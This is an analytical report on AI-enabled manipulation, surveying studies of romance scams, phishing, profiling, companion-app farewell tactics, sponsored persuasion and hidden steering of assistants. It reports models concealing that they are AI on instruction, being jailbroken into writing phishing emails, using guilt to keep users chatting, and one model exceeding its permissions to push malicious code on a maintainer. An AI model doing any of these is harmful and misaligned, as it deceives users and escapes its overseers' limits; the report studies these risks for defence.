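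The study had so few volunteers that the gap in compliance would have halved if three of them had decided differently. The comparison also favoured the model. The human partners had only six hours of training, whereas scammers in the compounds have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The apps differed too, so some volunteers may have preferred the model's productivity tool to the person's puzzle game. Because the volunteers had already agreed to talk, the study skipped the contact stage, when most targets drop out. The study is good evidence that a model can keep up a false friendship for a week, but only weak evidence that a model is more than twice as good at this as a professional scammer.

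After the researchers revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, but guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers. The conversations must have contained clues that most volunteers missed or explained away when they had no reason to look for them. A warning that an online friend might be a machine could therefore help some people if it reached them before they became attached.

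Phishing, in which a deceptive message gets someone to click on a link or give away information, needs much less trust, so researchers can test it on more people. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), a trial with 112 people, emails that humans had designed using expert rules drew clicks from 69–79% of recipients, while GPT-4's drew 30–44%. The gap had disappeared in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), which tested 101 people. Fully automated emails and those by human experts both drew clicks from 54% of recipients, and generic ones from 12%. The two trials used different people and emails, but a more gullible group in the second is unlikely to explain the change, because the generic emails did worse there than in the first.

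For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) recruited 108 older volunteers through two seniors' organisations in California and sent each of them up to three AI-written emails. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. Emails written by Meta's model accounted for eight of the 12, but these numbers are too small to rank the models.

This trial included no human-written emails, so it can't show that AI made older people easier to deceive. Clicking is also only the first step towards losing money. But the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual. Twelve clicks from 268 emails is about 45 per thousand, and a fraudster who can produce unlimited emails for almost nothing could make a living from a far lower click rate.

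### Choosing a target and hiding the machine

A message is more convincing when its writer knows something about the reader, but researching individuals used to be expensive. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can search online. It matched professional investigators at answering intrusive questions about consenting volunteers, at an eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers found their dossiers highly accurate and gave a median estimate of 30 hours for a person to compile one. One dossier described how a volunteer's father had disappeared from the family home, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know.

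With a tool like this, someone trying to frighten the woman who had £10,000 would not have to wait for her to mention that her father died in debt. The study measured the dossiers' accuracy and cost, but a good dossier doesn't guarantee a successful fraud.

A model can also learn about people by talking to them. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of research by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), involving more than 80,000 participants. The research includes a game in which 35 models and human players tried to infer a hidden personal fact across 5,060 conversations. Scammers rely on a similar skill at the contact stage, when they try to work out, without asking outright, whether a stranger has savings and is lonely. A stranger who has not agreed to play a game may give less away.

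The deception fails if the model admits to being an AI. AISI's *RealityTest* (2026) measured how often models do so. It first collected 3,152 questions from 784 people in 49 countries, who imagined being unsure whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Only 31% of the questions asked this directly. Many people took indirect approaches, such as asking about the other party's life or suggesting a video call. Direct questions were less common in the dating scenarios, probably because they would insult a real match.

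The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The models' answers disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed this most often, and Google's models were among the least likely to do so. The wording of the question affected the disclosure rate more than the choice of model did.

None of those roles included an instruction to conceal anything. When the researchers told the most honest models not to reveal that they were AI, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell to less than 5%, from almost 90% with no role to play. Gressel and colleagues had found much the same with older models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none of which disclosed that it was AI in 300 attempts. A fraudster will always tell the model to hide that it is AI, so the lower figures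 are the relevant ones for misuse.

### Extremist recruiters and false employees

Extremist recruiters work much like romance scammers. They look for someone who is isolated or angry, build a relationship, and ask for something in return, such as a donation, a journey or an attack. A single recruit can be enough to carry out an attack.

Natalia Gherman, who heads the UN Security Council's counter-terrorism directorate (CTED), told the Council on 11 September 2026 that extremists search social media and games for vulnerable people, especially the young. She linked advances in AI to greater speed, scale and precision (Xinhua, *Terrorism becomes more fragmented and diffuse*, 2026). CTED published a report on terrorist propaganda the same month. Global Issues' summary, *Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (2026), lists AI as one of several emerging trends,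 alongside violent games and footage of executions, but gives no estimate of how many people AI has helped to recruit. Earlier in the year, Alexandre Zouev, another UN counter-terrorism official, said that terrorist groups increasingly use AI to recruit people, including children (UN News, 2026).

These warnings deserve some weight because the officials presumably see intelligence that others don't, but the warnings contain no measurements. AISI's review also says that extremist groups are using AI to scale up recruitment, but it links to the CTED report for this, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, discusses cases such as a 2025 school stabbing in Finland in which the suspect used AI to draft his manifesto and prepare. It finds AI's specific impact hard to determine even there, and the Finnish case involved no recruiter.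 Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center, a security research organisation, told Rudaw in August 2025 that the Islamic State's use of AI was in its "nascent stages" and gave little cause for concern at the time, but that assessment is now more than a year old. This evidence suggests that extremists use AI, including for recruitment, but nobody has shown that it produces more recruits.

Fake job applicants use the same steps on an employer. AISI's review mentions state-linked groups that used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers at Western companies. They make contact through an application and build trust in interviews, and the company then gives them a salary and access to its systems. This appears to be a documented use of AI, but the review doesn't report how many applicants succeeded or how many would have failed without AI. Forged papers and a plausible work history may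 matter more than any answers a model generates for an interview.

One person with the right access can be a valuable target. AISI reports that in its own testing in the summer of 2026, a model trying to solve a cyber security challenge went beyond what it was allowed to do. Among other things, it tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. Nobody had told the model to do this, so the incident is an example of misalignment rather than misuse. But an attacker could ask a model to do the same thing, and other people's software may depend on a project that a single person maintains.

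### The objection that fraud is ordinary crime

Sceptics can reply that fraud is centuries old and societies survive it. Even $21 billion is less than 0.1% of what the American economy produces in a year. Fraud transfers money rather than destroying it, and laws, police forces and bank departments already exist to deal with it. On this view, a developer should reserve its list of severe risks for harms that existing institutions can't handle.

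AI threats should be ranked by uplift, meaning the harm that AI adds, and the sceptics are right that the total loss is the wrong figure to use. No one has measured uplift for fraud. If a syndicate uses ChatGPT to defraud the same people of the same amounts with fewer translators, the uplift for those victims is zero.

Their argument is weaker where it relies on existing institutions. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that fewer than 0.05% of the people behind these scams are ever caught, and that scam-linked accounts have laundered more than $75 billion in cryptocurrency in four years. They identified over 500 suspected compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. If syndicates replaced the workers with software, they might traffic fewer people, which would be a real benefit, but the police would also have fewer compounds to raid.

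Cheaper conversations could also change who is worth defrauding. Ignoring its other costs, a syndicate makes money from a group of targets if

chance that a target pays × amount taken > cost of the conversations per target

As an invented example, suppose that weeks of a worker's attention cost a scam syndicate $400 per target and that one target in 50 pays. The syndicate must take at least $20,000 from each victim to break even, so it drops anyone who doesn't have that much. If a model reduces the cost to $10, the break-even amount falls to $500, and it becomes profitable to spend seven weeks feigning affection for a cleaner with a month's wages in the bank. Trafficked labour was cheaper than models in 2025, so this change may not have happened yet. But it would create a new kind of harm, which would fall on people whom scammers currently ignore because they are poor.

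There is a strong case for devoting money and attention to fraud now, but a weaker case for including it in the capability thresholds that developers reserve for sudden, severe harm. Losses would probably grow over months and appear in bank records, which gives governments time to react. Recruitment fits those thresholds better, because a single recruit could kill many people without warning. The case for spending on it now is weaker, because there is much less evidence that AI makes such attacks more likely.

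### Where others can interrupt it

The companies that provide models see scammers' messages before the victims do. According to the insiders, managers banned Chinese models because they feared government surveillance, so much of the work ran on OpenAI's servers. But most of the text is friendly, which makes the scams hard to detect. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran them through three commercial content filters, including Meta's Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of conversations from a tax scam but didn't correctly identify any of the romance-baiting ones. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting conversations, each time for an irrelevant reason, such as mistaking a joke about awkwardness for harassment.

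The filters checked one message at a time, so Gressel and colleagues recommend looking for patterns across a whole conversation, such as sudden intimacy followed by a request for money. This would work best against fully automated scams, because when people ask for the money themselves, the provider may never see the request. The provider could instead look at activity across the account, since few honest users write romantic messages to thirty people under several names.

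The EU's AI Act and a Californian law require AI systems to disclose that they are AI in some circumstances. Developers could train models to admit this even when instructed not to, which would hinder automated scams. It would not hinder a worker who copies text from ChatGPT into WhatsApp, because a victim who asked whether they were talking to an AI would be asking a person, who can lie. Refusals help somewhat more. Heiding and Lermen found that Claude and GPT-5 were the least willing of six models to write phishing emails aimed at older people, but each of the other four complied with at least one simple type of request 70% of the time or more.

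Telecoms firms and messaging services have their best chance of stopping a scam at the contact stage, when a scammer messages hundreds of strangers from one number or account. They can slow or block these messages without reading them. Scammers know this and move promising targets early to encrypted apps, where the first platform can't monitor the conversation. For email, Heiding and Lermen suggest digital identities that let recipients verify a sender, and identity checks on anyone who registers a web domain.

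Investigators can also contact people while a scam is still going on. The FBI's Operation Level Up has warned more than 8,000 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud since 2024 and reduced their losses by over $500 million, according to HSToday. That is about $60,000 per person, but the total is small compared with the $8.6 billion that Americans lost to investment scams in 2025 alone.

Banks can stop a scam at the last step, when the victim tries to send money, and they don't need to know whether a machine wrote the messages. One of the people who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study, a retired physician aged 85, told them that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. A bank can delay a large first payment to a new account however persuasive the conversation was. But a customer who is in love may insist on paying, and cryptocurrency offers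 fewer such checks once the money has left the bank.

Employers can do something similar by meeting applicants in person before giving them access to anything important. Extremist recruitment often involves no payment or interview, so the people most likely to notice it are a teenager's family and the other players in the game.

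## The case for putting companion apps and commercial assistants first

A company that operates a chatbot already has daily users, while a fraudster or a state running an influence operation has to find or build an audience. The company also decides how the chatbot behaves, often keeps a record of what each user has told it, and usually acts within the law. People who put this pathway first expect the most common manipulator to be an ordinary business whose income depends on attention, attachment or sales. Such a business would gain very little from each conversation but could influence billions of them.

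By October 2026 more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Companion apps together have hundreds of millions of users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT.

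### How training for approval leads to flattery

Chatbots learn much of their manner from people's reactions. A developer shows people two replies to the same message, asks which they prefer, and trains the model to write more replies like the preferred one. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so the model learns to flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Each judgement usually covers a single short interaction, so training favours replies that please people immediately, even if a month of similar replies would do them no good.

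A company that sells subscriptions or advertising could go further and reward the model for longer sessions. Training would then probably favor a reply that raises a new question over one that wishes the user good night and ends the session. After enough training, the chatbot would discourage people from leaving, even though no employee had asked for that. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) points out that companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which benefit when people stay longer. But outsiders can't see how these companies train their models, so the idea that they reward longer sessions is an inference from their incentives.

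There is better evidence that models in general are becoming friendlier. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much their behavior encouraged a relationship with the user. The scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose by almost a point a year.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Kirk and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, then tested what this friendliness does to people. They took Llama 3.1 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, and identified a pattern in its internal activity that produces relationship-seeking behaviour. They made five versions of the model by strengthening or weakening that pattern. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and confided in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. Each of the 2,028 adults was randomly assigned one version and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either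 about personal matters or about British politics.

After one conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to four points because the warm versions had become less appealing and the cold ones more so. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful.

Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Over the month, people with a warm version reported feeling about six points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end they were almost six points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Participants felt less and less understood, but sadness still increased in every group, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access.

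At the end, participants could leave immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to the model only once, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two groups. Moderately warm versions drew the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also drew many, so the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall.

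For 23% of participants, sadness at parting from the model grew while enjoyment fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 11 given a warm model and personal topics instead of a cold model and politics. That is a high rate for a popular product, but the pattern is far from a clinical diagnosis of addiction. The warm models temporarily lifted people's mood after each conversation but did not improve their mental health or reduce their loneliness over the month.

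Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that level. So a company that chose its chatbot's personality based on first impressions would tend to pick one that people later find hard to give up.

The most relevant result for persuasion may be that people relied slightly more on the warm versions, where reliance included acting on their advice. The difference was less than three points, and nobody in the trial used the attachment to sell anything. Scammers in guarded compounds do use attachment this way, and a company could too.

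### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues looked for manipulation when a user tries to leave a conversation. They had GPT-4o play a user on six popular companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers checked every reply for six tactics, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, claiming to be hurt, or hinting at something the user would miss.

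| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used these tactics, so a companion app can work without them. The audit doesn't show whether the other companies designed the replies, rewarded them in training or failed to notice them.

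To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who received an ordinary goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those told that the chatbot had "one more thing" to say stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics tested, including a reply in which the character grabbed the user's arm, also kept people longer.

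Curiosity kept people in the conversation when the chatbot hinted at a secret, and anger led them to write more when it was needy or controlling. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. Three-quarters of those who replied again said once more that they were leaving, and many were just being polite.

On an app with a million farewells a day, an extra 82 seconds each would add almost 23,000 hours of use a day. The real gain would probably be smaller, since regular users would soon learn that the secret wasn't worth staying for. In a later experiment, manipulative farewells also made people more likely to say they would abandon the app or complain about it, especially if the language was needy or coercive. A company that tracked both extra use and these reactions would have good reason to drop messages in which the companion grabs the user's arm and keep those that hint at a secret, which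 hardly anyone resented.

### Recommendations that look like advice

A shopping assistant can influence people without making them fond of it. Suppose someone asks for a novel to read on holiday. The assistant searches a catalogue and finds five that fit, one of which has a paying sponsor. It has hidden instructions to favour that one, so it describes the sponsored novel warmly and at length and links it to something the user said earlier. It gives each of the others a flat sentence and a small warning. The user still appears to choose freely among the five.

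*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 2,012 American readers of ebooks. Each chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

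| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named the books they thought were being promoted, and the detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

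Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference to how often people chose sponsored books until the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. Even then, it rarely lied. It was enthusiastic about the sponsored book in almost every conversation, but people were most likely to choose that book when the chatbot also added caveats to the alternatives or described them dully. Such selective use of facts makes manipulation hard to distinguish from honest advice.

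Disclosure didn't help much. "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. With about 400 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to a reduction of 12 points. The researchers also ran the labelled version three weeks after the unlabelled one, with different volunteers, so the groups may have differed in other ways. More than half of the people who had been told that the chatbot was promoting some books still picked one of them.

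The stakes were very low. About two-thirds of participants took a dollar instead of the book when offered the choice, so they lost almost nothing by following the chatbot's suggestion. The researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse than the others on average. The experiment therefore found considerable process harm but hardly any outcome harm.

Real sponsors may be less benign. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test in which Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 models towards a sponsored flight, and most recommended it even though it cost about twice as much as the alternative. Users can defend against this quite easily by adding a short prompt. The most effective of four such prompts cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold across ten downloadable models and eliminated them in two of OpenAI's. But users have to suspect something first, and only 22% of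 the people whom Salvi's chatbot tried to persuade noticed any bias. Similarly, *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports that the 179 participants in a study by Tang and colleagues often failed to recognise advertisements in a chatbot's replies and sometimes preferred the replies that did not disclose them.

### How advertising works in assistants now

Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe were already using people's chat histories to choose advertisements when *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) appeared. Google extended advertising to its AI Overviews in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT in early 2026. ChatGPT's advertisements now run in 89 countries. By the end of August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, which helps pay for the free version, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

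In ChatGPT's ad system, a language model reads the conversation and nominates advertisements that might fit, while a separate search looks for others. Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the system works out what someone wants from several messages and auctions the ad space. This all happens outside the system that writes ChatGPT's answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

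If that separation holds, ChatGPT's advertisements are closer to the neutral placements in Salvi's experiment, which had little effect, than to the chatbot that persuaded 61% of people. The 61% figure suggests what an operator could achieve by adding an instruction, which users would have trouble detecting. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) cites an estimate that about 2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025 sought a product or service recommendation. At that rate, if each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week, they would make about 24 million such requests a week.

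In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which are closer to the persuasive version. As OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes, a user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. The user knows who is paying, as in the labelled version of the experiment, where 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. People who click on an advertisement also at least expect a sales pitch.

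Personal agents such as Dots raise a harder problem. The user may never see the alternatives to what the agent buys, so there is no obvious place to put a label. The important questions are then whether the agent's operator earns more from some sellers than from others, and whether the user can find out.

### Character.AI, children and people in crisis

The most serious accusations concern children. Character.AI offers chatbots that play millions of characters, many created by users. Private lawsuits allege that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of state attorneys general alleges the company marketed the app as harmless entertainment while knowing that it "posed serious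 safety risks". These are claims by one side in a legal dispute, and a suicide can have many causes.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million of debt. It blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The bankruptcy is therefore not evidence that the allegations are true.

Two American consumer groups tested a Character.AI character that posed as a therapist, and it promised that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me", according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. In November, the company was preparing to auction its platform along with the private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of which belonged to registered minors. Children had told the app's "therapist" and "physician"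 characters about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

Whoever owns a companion app can change how its characters behave towards people who already trust them, so a risk assessment that considers only the present owner is incomplete. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, for example, won the auction for Character.AI, and forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and Character.AI says the buyer will maintain its safety and privacy standards. If the court approves the sale, which is due for a hearing on 7 and 8 December, adults' chat histories will transfer with the platform. The buyer was formed the day before Character.AI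 selected its opening bid, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the buyer's financial backer confidential. Nothing suggests that the buyer intends any harm.

AISI's trial can't establish whether companion apps endanger people in crisis, because it covered adults from the general population, under careful monitoring, for a few minutes a day. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,028 people would probably miss the harm. At that rate, an app with 20 million users would seriously harm 2,000 of them.

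### Whether a design fault counts as misuse

Sceptics can object that none of this is misuse, because a company that rewards longer sessions wants revenue and doesn't intend to harm anyone. On this view, a chatbot that discourages users from leaving is a badly designed product, like a car with weak brakes.

That is right for a company that doesn't know what its chatbot has learned to do. It is less convincing once the company has read the transcripts, seen that guilt keeps people online and left the system as it is. And it is wrong for the sponsored assistant, because someone has to write the instruction to favour one product and hide the reason. That person intends to influence customers by bypassing their judgement, even if nobody intends to harm them.

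The objection does affect the choice of remedy. Refusals, monitoring and account bans are aimed at misuse by the customer, but here the culprit may be the developer or a business that pays it well. Consumer law therefore suits this pathway better than a capability threshold does. Owners with political aims can bias an assistant in much the same way, but consumer law offers less protection against that.

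### Benefits to lonely people

A second objection is that companions help people, and some evidence supports it. In an earlier study by De Freitas and other colleagues, people talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day over a week. De Freitas and colleagues report that such conversations can relieve loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. Many users have nobody else to talk to late at night, and a rule that removed their companion would harm them. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, some users reported something like grief.

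AISI's trial found no such benefit after four weeks, and neither study followed anyone for a year. Both results could be right, since the mood lift in the trial also faded over time. Loneliness may also respond differently in people who seek out a companion than in a sample of the general public.

The benefits of companion apps are a strong reason not to ban them, but they don't justify manipulative farewells. Flourish scored zero for these, so a companion app can do without them. Commercial assistants have benefits too. People in Salvi's experiment were more satisfied with the chatbots, including those that steered them, than with the search page.

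### What the law requires, and what it could require

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The details vary, but the laws mostly concern telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to users in crisis and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

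New York and California have since gone further. A New York law signed on 28 October bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18 from 1 January, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The ban also covers users whose age the company hasn't checked, and the state can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The law defines companions broadly enough to include general assistants, as Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) points out. But it exempts chatbots that can only discuss a business's own products, which might leave out some of the bots run by businesses with the strongest motive to sell.

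California's new law, signed in September, requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the state's wider package limits chatbot sessions. The package also requires independent audits of the risks to children.

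Most of these new protections are for minors. Adults rely on general consumer law, which eight states invoked in October when they sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. In Europe, Article 5 of the AI Act could apply to a manipulative companion or shopping assistant, but spending a few extra minutes online or buying a slightly worse book would not count as the significant harm it requires.

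Regulators could require more than labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest requiring companies to separate recommendations from commercial aims, letting independent auditors inspect the hidden instructions, and limiting the persuasive techniques that shopping agents may use. An auditor who could read those instructions would find a command to favour one airline much sooner than a customer would. Training is harder to inspect than instructions, so regulators would do better to test how companions behave. They could, for instance, require a chatbot to let users leave the first time they say goodbye.

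App stores could run that test themselves. All six apps in De Freitas's audit were on Google's Play Store, and 200 scripted farewells per app were enough to distinguish Flourish from PolyBuzz. Apple and Google could require apps to pass a similar check before listing them, repeat it after each major update, and require age checks or a working crisis response from any app that offers companionship. But they take a commission on many of the subscriptions these apps sell, which gives them a reason to be lenient. They also have no control over chatbots that people open in a browser.

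## The case for putting hidden steering of widely used assistants first

Hidden steering means changing an assistant's answers to influence its users without telling them. Anyone who controlled ChatGPT's answers could slant them towards a cause for more than a billion people, without having to find an audience. People who put this threat first think its reach makes it the most serious, even if each user's opinions shift only slightly.

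A change to a single assistant would also push all its users in the same direction at the same time. When many separate campaigns use persuasive models, they argue for different things, so some of their effects cancel out.

Suppose a country is about to vote on a tax on data centres, and someone wants the most popular assistant to help defeat it. The assistant never tells anyone how to vote, but when a user asks about the tax, electricity prices or local jobs, it mentions the employers who might move abroad and leaves out how much the tax would raise for hospitals. Every sentence is accurate, so a user who checked the answer would find no errors.

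### Who could steer an assistant

The assistant's owner could order the change, and in this case would save money by doing so. A government could demand it from the owner, using contracts, licences or the threat of prosecution. An insider or intruder, such as an engineer with strong political views or a spy with a stolen password, could make it without the owner's knowledge. The model could also slant its answers to serve aims it acquired in training, without anyone ordering it.

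Steering is misuse when a person decides to do it, whether an owner, a government or an intruder, and misalignment when the model itself does it. Assessors often consider the two together, partly because users would see the same slanted answers either way. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* also presents influence over people as one step in how developers could lose control of a model. A model working against its developer might need someone to act for it, so a test of how well it persuades is relevant to both risks.

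The usual safeguards, refusals and monitoring, are little help against an owner, who can switch them off.

### Where steering can enter

A developer's earliest opportunity to steer the assistant is before training, when it could remove articles that favour the tax from the data or add thousands that oppose it. Outsiders seldom see the data behind a commercial model, and even the developer would struggle to trace an answer back to particular articles. But this method is imprecise, and so slow that the vote might be over before the new model was ready.

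Fine-tuning, a later round of training on chosen examples or ratings, is quicker and gives more control. The developer could reward answers that dwell on lost jobs, and outsiders would see only the model's behaviour unless the developer published its weights. In three experiments by AISI, with 19 models and more than 76,000 people, extra training and prompting did the most to make models more persuasive. Any customer can write a prompt, but the developer can apply both methods to everyone's assistant.

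The fastest way to steer an assistant secretly is through its system prompt, a text that the operator puts before every conversation and that users don't normally see. The operator can change it for everyone within minutes. This method is also the easiest to expose, because users can sometimes get the model to repeat the text. Some companies publish their system prompts, but outsiders can't easily confirm that the published version is the one in use.

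An assistant that searches the web can also favour some sources over others. Users see the links it cites but not the pages it left out, so they would have to repeat the search to notice that, for example, every study supporting a tax was missing. Outsiders can exploit web searches too, by planting false claims for assistants to find, but the assistant's owner can simply change the rules for choosing sources.

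### Experiments with biased assistants

Some of the earliest experiments used writing assistants, which suggest the next few words as a person types. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

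Some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, later ran two more experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, and the assistant's suggestions favoured the tests. People who saw the suggestions ended up more favourable to the tests than people who wrote unaided, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

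The other experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about a subject such as the death penalty or fracking. Their opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. Most people who saw biased suggestions thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference.

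*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how hidden steering might work. Writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already chosen which ideas they saw. For example, a man writing to his newspaper about a data-centre tax would reject a suggestion he thought was false, but he would not see a suggestion about hospitals if the assistant left it out.

Chatbots can have a similar effect. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, now an old model, without mentioning bias. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans, and could revise their budget after discussing it with the model. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share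 by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

The biased versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations, such as security or fairness. About 54% of the people who had a biased version recognised the bias, and they shifted about as much as those who didn't, though the study was too small to rule out that recognising the bias gave modest protection. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that warning Americans that a model was politically biased made it less persuasive. Warnings may work better against a chatbot that argues openly than against a suggestion that a writer has absorbed into their own argument.

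All of these experiments gave people a task on the subject the assistant was biased about. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something much closer to real steering in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and had registered voters from three American states use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups for another eight weeks.

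One group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The other groups used an unmodified assistant, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of hidden steering | One openly persuasive conversation |
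|---|---|---|
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point shift in the hypothetical vote could be due to chance. The steered assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. Even at this low rate, people in the steered group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it, although their use didn't measurably fall.

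This is the best evidence against putting steering first. The researchers chose a subject on which they expected opinions to move easily, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. But they changed only the system prompt. An owner could also retrain the model, select its sources, and continue for years. Even a one-point shift, if real, could decide a close vote, though votes for well-known candidates would probably be harder to shift than votes on a policy few people have thought about.

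### Grok in 2025

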